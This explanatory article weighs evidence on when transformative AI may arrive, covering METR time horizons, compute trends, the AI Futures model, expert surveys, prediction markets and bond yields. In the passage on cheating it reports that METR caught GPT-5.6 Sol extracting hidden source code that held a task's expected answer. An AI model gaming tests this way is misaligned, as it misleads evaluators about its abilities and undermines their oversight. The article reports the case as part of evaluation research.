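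The forecast can be partly tested before its final date. In Crox's central scenario, AI can do 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. Davidson counts a task if handing it over to AI would be profitable and an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. Both conditions are open to argument, so it will be hard to agree on the percentage.

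The requirement itself is harder to test. If effective compute passes $10^{35}$ FLOP and nothing transformative happens, a defender of the model can move to a higher anchor. But each move would push the forecast date back further than it would today, because developers can't keep increasing physical computation by a factor of 3.6 each year. Crox expected that pace to last only until about 2030, when each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for its next generation of models.

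Suppose that in 2030 developers still need 1,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, they would reach that level in 2033. If their budgets stopped growing and only hardware efficiency (about 1.35-fold a year) and algorithms (3-fold) continued to improve, effective compute would grow about 4-fold a year and they would reach it in 2035. It would take longer if finding better algorithms also required ever-larger experiments. A forecaster who relies on computing power should therefore give transformative AI a higher chance of arriving in each year before the slowdown than in each year after it.

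## Can a date be estimated from trends in what AI can do?

Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, and nobody knows how much of it transformative AI needs. Some forecasters therefore extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

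### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks in software and AI research that a computer can score. For the original version of the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, combined two existing task collections with 66 new, shorter tasks and timed people with relevant expertise on them. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image-recognition model takes about four hours. METR then gives AI models the same tasks and records how often they succeed.

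Models tend to do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model has a horizon of one hour and $b$ is 1, it should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, which may be only a few minutes.

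In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table also includes later figures from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
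| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

### From 16 hours to a working year

Working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year comes to 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. How long that takes depends on which part of METR's record a forecaster extends.

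| Doubling time | Models behind it | Time for seven doublings | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Released since 2024 | 1.7 years | around the start of 2028 |
| 131 days | Released since 2023 | 2.5 years | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | Released since 2019 | 3.7 years | early 2030 |

These estimates are not independent, because the longer records include the same recent models. A forecaster who uses the 89-day figure assumes that growth sped up around 2024 and will stay fast. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts instead that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It argues that developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but that once it takes up a sizable share,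 this spending can grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

So far there is no clear sign of this. In November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why that is not a date for transformative AI

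Nobody has shown that a 2,000-hour horizon, or any other, corresponds to transformative AI. The figure is about one working year, which is a convenient length. An AI that could complete year-long programming projects might still be unable to run a laboratory or look after patients. The same method applied to writing or graphic design could also produce a very different curve.

A 50% success rate is also low for most purposes. For the early version of Mythos that METR tested, the 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take more than nine doublings, which puts the date seven months later than the 50% estimate at the fastest of the three rates and 15 months later at the slowest. Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. If we take 16 hours as the 50% horizon and assume that the logistic curve holds throughout, the model would be 99% reliable only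 on tasks that take a person about four minutes. The curve is a poor guide that far from its midpoint, but the estimate shows that a 16-hour horizon is little evidence that a model can be left unsupervised.

The longest horizons are barely measurable. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who warned that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". METR needs tasks that are too hard for a model as well as tasks it can do, and only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the confidence interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap of between three and four doublings, which would take about 11 months at the fast rate and two years at the slow one.

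Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated such attempts. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2028 starting from the lower figure, or about a year earlier starting from the higher one. METR considers neither figure reliable.

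The choice of tasks affects the trend as well. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, because its tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of its own peers. The complaint about the tasks seems to me the more damaging, because a constant error in the human times would hardly affect the trend. If every person METR timed had taken twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice what it should be,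 and correcting this would delay the forecast by just one doubling time.

METR's November update tries to address the complaint about realism. In one new test, models designed evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

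### Saturated tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most other tests are even less suitable for extrapolation because they soon saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Sarma and colleagues report that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, less than two years after the best score on the easier tiers was 2%. It also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got 62.7% with its standard setup, and 99.9% only with a setup that used features OpenAI had designed. A saturated test shows that AI has passed a certain level, but not by how much or how fast it is still improving.

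The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many tests into one scale, estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Suppose an old model gets 60% on an easy test, a newer one gets 95% on that test and 20% on a hard one, and the newest gets 70% on the hard one. The oldest and newest models never took the same test, but they can be compared because the middle model took both. By August 2026, the best models' scores on the index were rising by about 15 points a year.

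The index ranks models well, but the size of the gap between two scores is much harder to interpret. A ten-point gap between two weak models may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gap between two strong ones, so a straight line on the index doesn't have to mean steady progress in anything else. No one knows what score would correspond to transformative AI, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

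### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project used such trends to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", and published its model alongside *AI 2027*. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons. Another predicted when AI would master RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, and then added time for the differences between those problems and real work.

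In 2025 a blogger called titotal examined the model in detail and argued that it had very little empirical support. One of titotal's main criticisms concerned the possibility that time horizons would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

This assumption greatly affects the date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. An AI that starts with a 16-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 21 months. One that starts at a single minute, nearly a thousand times lower, takes 33 months. With constant four-month doublings, the two would take 28 and 67 months. The date therefore depends less on how capable AI is today if growth accelerates strongly.

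Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had given this kind of growth a 45% chance, not assumed it. They expect that beyond some length, longer tasks are not much harder, so going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than from one-day to ten-day tasks. But they conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They said that even without superexponential growth, the model would give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

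titotal also objected that they had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and then used their own judgement instead. They answered that the curve levelled off at 0.5, when reference solutions already scored 1.0. They were right about this, since the best AI score reached 1.13 by the end of 2025. titotal was right that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical run of the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland apologised for the graph and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes.

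The forecasters defended the model overall as the "least bad" one available. That may be true, but it doesn't answer titotal's main point, that the dates came largely from their judgement. The model therefore deserves about as much weight as their considered opinion.

The project's current model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The authors no longer rely only on time horizons, partly because they doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to this milestone. They also use revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, and estimate how much the leading company would earn when it reached the milestone.

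Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If uplift is now $U_0$, the milestone requires $U_1$, and the excess over 1 doubles every $D$ months, then

$$\text{months to wait} = D \times \log_2\frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study of programmers found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 with Kokotajlo's other numbers would move the date to spring 2029.

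Like Davidson's model, the full version lets AI speed up AI research. The supply of computing power and the time needed to train new models with the improved algorithms limit this feedback loop.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing, but they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

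### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback loop affects the date more than almost anything else in the model. The most detailed evidence on whether it has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 staff over eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

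METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

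The 1.9 figure also has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than in that period, the speed-up falls to about 1.5. The figure also depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the report convincing, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

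Employees report much larger effects. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Even if the figure were correct, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to finish.

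*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at the research tasks OpenAI's staff actually give them. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

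This is rapid improvement from a low level. Ramez Naam, a writer on technology trends, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it contradicts the forecasts based on benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

A rough calculation suggests why people can read the same data so differently. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, hardly any growth. The 80% estimates are especially uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points and neither group of tasks came near 80% success. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents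 improved, which would hide some of the progress.

If checking an agent's work is quick, a company can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, so the 50% trend is the relevant one. If checking takes almost as long as doing the work, Naam's 80% figure is the better guide, and full automation looks much further away.

METR has also measured directly whether AI agents can improve AI training at a competitive cost. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. On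 this task, agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements, which is evidence against a strong feedback loop by mid-2026. Newer models might do better, and researchers can gain more from using AI as an assistant than these tests of agents working alone show.

METR's report on Anthropic nevertheless changed several forecasts. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, AI's effect on research had fallen furthest short of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define its arrival as the point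 at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

That is a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. At the bottom of METR's range, with 80% of the acceleration still due to AI, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2 times. The forecast also requires AI to take over the parts of research that depend on judgement, where METR's November tests found it weakest. The forecast will be difficult to score because it assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. If AI companies deliberately slow down, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would not have been tested.

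## What do experts, forecasters and markets expect, and how can their forecasts be combined?

The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on the judgement of a few people. Surveys can show whether their views are unusual. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect high-level machine intelligence. It is the largest and longest-running survey of its kind, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

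| Fieldwork | Replies (response rate) | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It published the results in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

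Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so a large change is understandable. But Grace and colleagues report that the dates for 32 specific tasks included in both of those surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks the date moved later. Researchers changed their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence much more than their forecasts for these tasks, which makes it hard to say what they had learned.

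Some of the predicted dates for individual tasks already look far too late. In 2023, respondents expected it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. By August 2026, the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence thought AI had arguably written a paper that met this standard.

### Why the wording matters so much

The combined forecasts for tasks and for occupations were 69 years apart in 2023 and still 56 years apart in the latest round. Grace and colleagues note several differences between the questions that might help explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last. Thinking through particular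 jobs may have made automating all of them seem harder. They most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work, the category where AI has since advanced fastest.

A second framing effect is easier to measure. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057. Nobody knows which format gives better answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally, which gave a combined date of 2047.

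This 17-year difference is almost as large as the shift from 2060 to 2042 between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. The shift is still meaningful, because AI Impacts used nearly the same questions each time and any constant bias would cancel out. The surveys are better evidence of a change in researchers' expectations than of AI arriving in any particular year.

The combined date also depends on statistical choices. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement. For example, someone who gives full automation a 30% chance within 50 years has not said when the chance reaches 50%. The fitted curve supplies that date, so a year like 2116 depends partly on the curve's shape.

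### Who answers

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. That is somewhat reassuring, but the people in each group who replied may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

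Portfolio notes that the latest AI Impacts sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. Researchers at these companies may know the most about current systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found in 25 interviews that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at these companies.

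Survey results vary even with the choice of conference. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were more certain of them.

The most recent poll gives much earlier dates, but it is weak evidence. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Because these percentages total more than 100, at least 19 of the 103 must have thought both that such AI was here or at most five years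 away and that it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These views are consistent if the researchers expect the breakthrough soon, but it is bold to predict when a breakthrough will happen.

### A panel and a forecasting site

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI. To meet its demanding standard, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

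People who quote these years often leave out the condition. If an expert thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, then she gives AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5), and her unconditional median is later than 2050.

The panel's date is later than the 2042 from AI Impacts' survey, even though the definitions alone suggest it should be earlier, because high-level machine intelligence has to do physical work and be cheaper than people. Part of the difference may be that the panel's date includes the time experts take to agree that AGI has arrived, which could be years, judging by the arguments of 2026.

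A forecast of what a panel will say can be mistaken for the probability of the outcome itself. In an earlier round, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed roughly a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as the scenario's probability, then corrected it after criticism from readers including titotal, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert might answer 23% because she sees about a one-in-four chance that nearly everyone will call progress rapid, or because she is sure progress will be slow but expects about a quarter of her colleagues to disagree.

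Metaculus averages the forecasts of anyone who takes part, and its dates for AGI have become much earlier. Sarma and colleagues put its median at about 2070 in 2020. According to Epoch AI, the median was 2039 in October 2022, when 314 people had made forecasts. Sarma and colleagues put it at 2033 in early 2026, and Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters.

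The forecast date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, has instead moved later. In March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, forecasters expected it in about two years. By July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028. Models improved enormously in between, so the shift is probably due to the question's specific requirements. One system must pass a particular kind of Turing test and several exams, and also learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. AI companies have little reason to arrange that demonstration, so forecasters can push the date back without lowering their expectations of AI's capabilities.

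Forecasts need precise criteria if someone has to decide whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues think such criteria usually bias forecasts towards earlier dates, because a list of tests is easier to satisfy than a broad idea of general intelligence. The weakly general question shows that precise criteria can also bias forecasts towards later dates.

### Forecasts from AI companies

Leaders of AI companies generally expect powerful AI sooner than any of these groups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues say he reaffirmed his timeline, but the new range extends to January 2028. *The Economics of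 Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided.

These people see evidence long before outsiders do. OpenAI reported in July 2026, for example, that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which its managers would have seen as it happened. But a company that says AGI is near finds it easier to raise money and hire researchers. Sceptics can have a stake too. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, has long promoted an alternative design of his own.

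One can allow for such interests by asking how much more likely someone would be to make a statement if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI within three years with 90% probability if it were that close, and with 60% probability if it were not, because investors like to hear it. The Bayes factor is only 1.5, so the prediction would raise a 10% probability to 14%. The same person's private decision to delay retirement or sell shares could be more informative than the prediction. By this standard, Clark's forecast adds little to the internal data behind it, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the forecast among the best evidence that progress is accelerating.

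Investment is harder to dismiss as talk. Large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by Sarma and colleagues' count, while the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom cost about $500 million over a decade. But companies may also spend out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first, so an executive who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving soon could rationally build the same data centres as one who puts the chance at 80%.

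### What interest rates imply

Real-money prediction markets should discourage idle claims, but they work poorly for questions that take decades to resolve. Suppose a contract costs 75 cents and pays $1 in twenty years if AGI has not arrived by then. A trader who thinks the chance of a payout is 80% expects a gain of about 7% over the whole period. The same money at 4% interest would earn 119%, so she has no reason to buy the contract and correct its price.

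The bond market avoids this problem because bonds pay interest and people already hold them for decades. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that bond prices contain an implicit forecast of AI. People would see less point in saving if they expected AI to make them far richer in twenty years or to kill everyone. If they expected to be richer, they would also want to borrow against their future income. In both cases, lenders would demand higher real (after-inflation) interest rates.

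The standard relationship is the Ramsey formula:

$$r = \delta + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\delta$ is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\theta$ is how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If $\delta$ is 1%, $\theta$ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate should be 3%. If everyone knew consumption was about to grow by 30% a year, the real rate should be 31%. A yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher $\delta$, so a 10% risk would add roughly ten percentage points to the real rate.

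At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.6%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were not pricing in a high probability of transformative AI, safe or otherwise, in the next thirty years.

The words "high probability" matter a great deal here. In an economic explosion, a bond's fixed payment would be worth almost nothing to an already rich holder, and after extinction it would be worth nothing at all. A 20% chance of either therefore lowers the bond's price by at most about 20%. Spread over thirty years, that is a small change in yield. If $p$ is the probability and $T$ the bond's length in years, the largest possible increase is

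$$-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 30-year yield | Largest rise in a 10-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points | 23 points |

The 30-year real yield was still below zero in March 2022 and rose more than 1.6 points that year, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Movements that large would hide the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI, though the effect of near-certainty would still be obvious. Ten-year bonds seem to be a better test of short timelines only if the world has already changed enormously by the time they mature. A laboratory could build AGI in 2030, and consumption could still be growing at an ordinary rate in 2036.

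The argument has other weak points. It treats the economy as if one typical person owned everything. If workers fear that AI will take their wages, they may save more, which pushes rates down. Bond traders may also not have thought about AGI, though a trader who has could profit before it arrives, once other traders agree. High rates would be ambiguous too, because large government deficits and heavy borrowing to build data centres can also raise them.

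In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined changes in US bond yields, instead of their level, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell for both government and corporate bonds and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that transformative AI was closer. In a simple economic model, the fall means investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

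It may also mean that investors had expected more from those models. Prices respond to surprises, so a disappointing release could lower yields even if investors still thought AGI was near. Two years of releases is a small sample, and other economic news affects yields in the weeks after each release. Both studies used data from before the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in 2026. They are good evidence that markets were not confident of imminent transformation, but they do little to rule out a one-in-five chance of it.

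### Averaging forecasts that disagree

Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 5%, 30% and 70% chance of arriving by 2035. The simplest way to combine them is to take the mean, which is 35%. Another is to convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean, which means multiplying the $n$ odds together and taking the $n$th root:

$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(o_1 \times o_2 \times \cdots \times o_n\right)^{1/n}$$

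The odds are 0.053, 0.43 and 2.33. The last two multiply to about 1, so the product of all three is 0.053. Its cube root is 0.37, which is a probability of 27%.

Which answer is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If each uses a different model, and only one of the three models is right but nobody knows which, the mean is correct. If all three are weighing incomplete evidence, the geometric mean makes more sense, because it averages the strength of their evidence. But it is very sensitive to extreme confidence. If the first forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would fall only slightly, to 33%, while the geometric mean would fall to 9%. A forecaster who said 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other two said.

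In a 2023 review, Epoch AI combined forecasts of transformative AI using weights set by its staff. It took the mean of five formal models and the geometric mean of five sets of personal or group judgements. The combined models gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while the combined judgements gave 57%. Weighting the models equally would have lowered their figure to 20%. Epoch AI warned that the choice of averaging method mattered even more than the weights. The forecasts also had different targets, so no average of them is strictly the probability of any one event.

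### Why agreement can mislead

Averaging also ignores how much information forecasters share. Suppose three people each start with a 10% probability of AGI within ten years, and each then finds evidence with a Bayes factor of 6. Each moves to 40%, so both kinds of average also give 40%.

Suppose three forecasters each start at 10% and move to 40% after seeing new evidence. If they all read the same METR chart, their combined forecast should stay at 40%. It should be much higher if each found independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 6, so three pieces raise them from 1:9 to 24:1, or 96%. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell how much their agreement should count without knowing what evidence each forecaster used.

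In AI forecasting, the sources overlap a great deal. Cotra's biological anchors model was one of Epoch AI's five models, and the personal forecast she derived from it was one of the five judgements. Karnofsky's forecast also drew on several of the models. Epoch AI's staff trusted the Samotsvety group's judgement most. That group chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus, whose forecast was also in the average.

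Large surveys have the same problem. If $n$ people's errors have an average correlation of $c$, their average is about as accurate as that of this many independent people:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

If the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, the average forecast of AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers is about as accurate as that of ten independent researchers. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about as accurate as that of two. A large sample shows precisely what researchers think on average, but it does little to correct a mistake most of them share, such as underestimating how fast AI would learn mathematics.

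Sarma and colleagues say that forecast dates have moved earlier across "multiple independent forecasting approaches", and treat this as stronger evidence. They also acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. This undermines their claim that the approaches are independent. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers were all watching the same models improve, so their shift towards earlier dates is probably closer to one large update than to three separate confirmations.

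### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. The semiconductor industry based its official roadmaps on Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of transistors on a chip. Moore called the observation "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind the predicted pace expected to lose to its rivals. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could have a similar effect if it persuades investors to pay for larger data centres.

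A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could just as easily delay it, by frightening governments into restricting training runs. Forecasters who take this seriously have to predict how people will react to forecasts as well as how the technology will develop. The influence of forecasts on behavior also makes it harder to treat company investment as independent evidence, because the companies that announce the earliest dates are often the ones spending the most.

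### Which signals are robust?

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about AI timelines.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Computing power is necessary but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
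| Continued returns from scaling up models | Medium | Assumes that current methods continue |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to inputs |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement between disciplines |

The ratings are easy to misread. They describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

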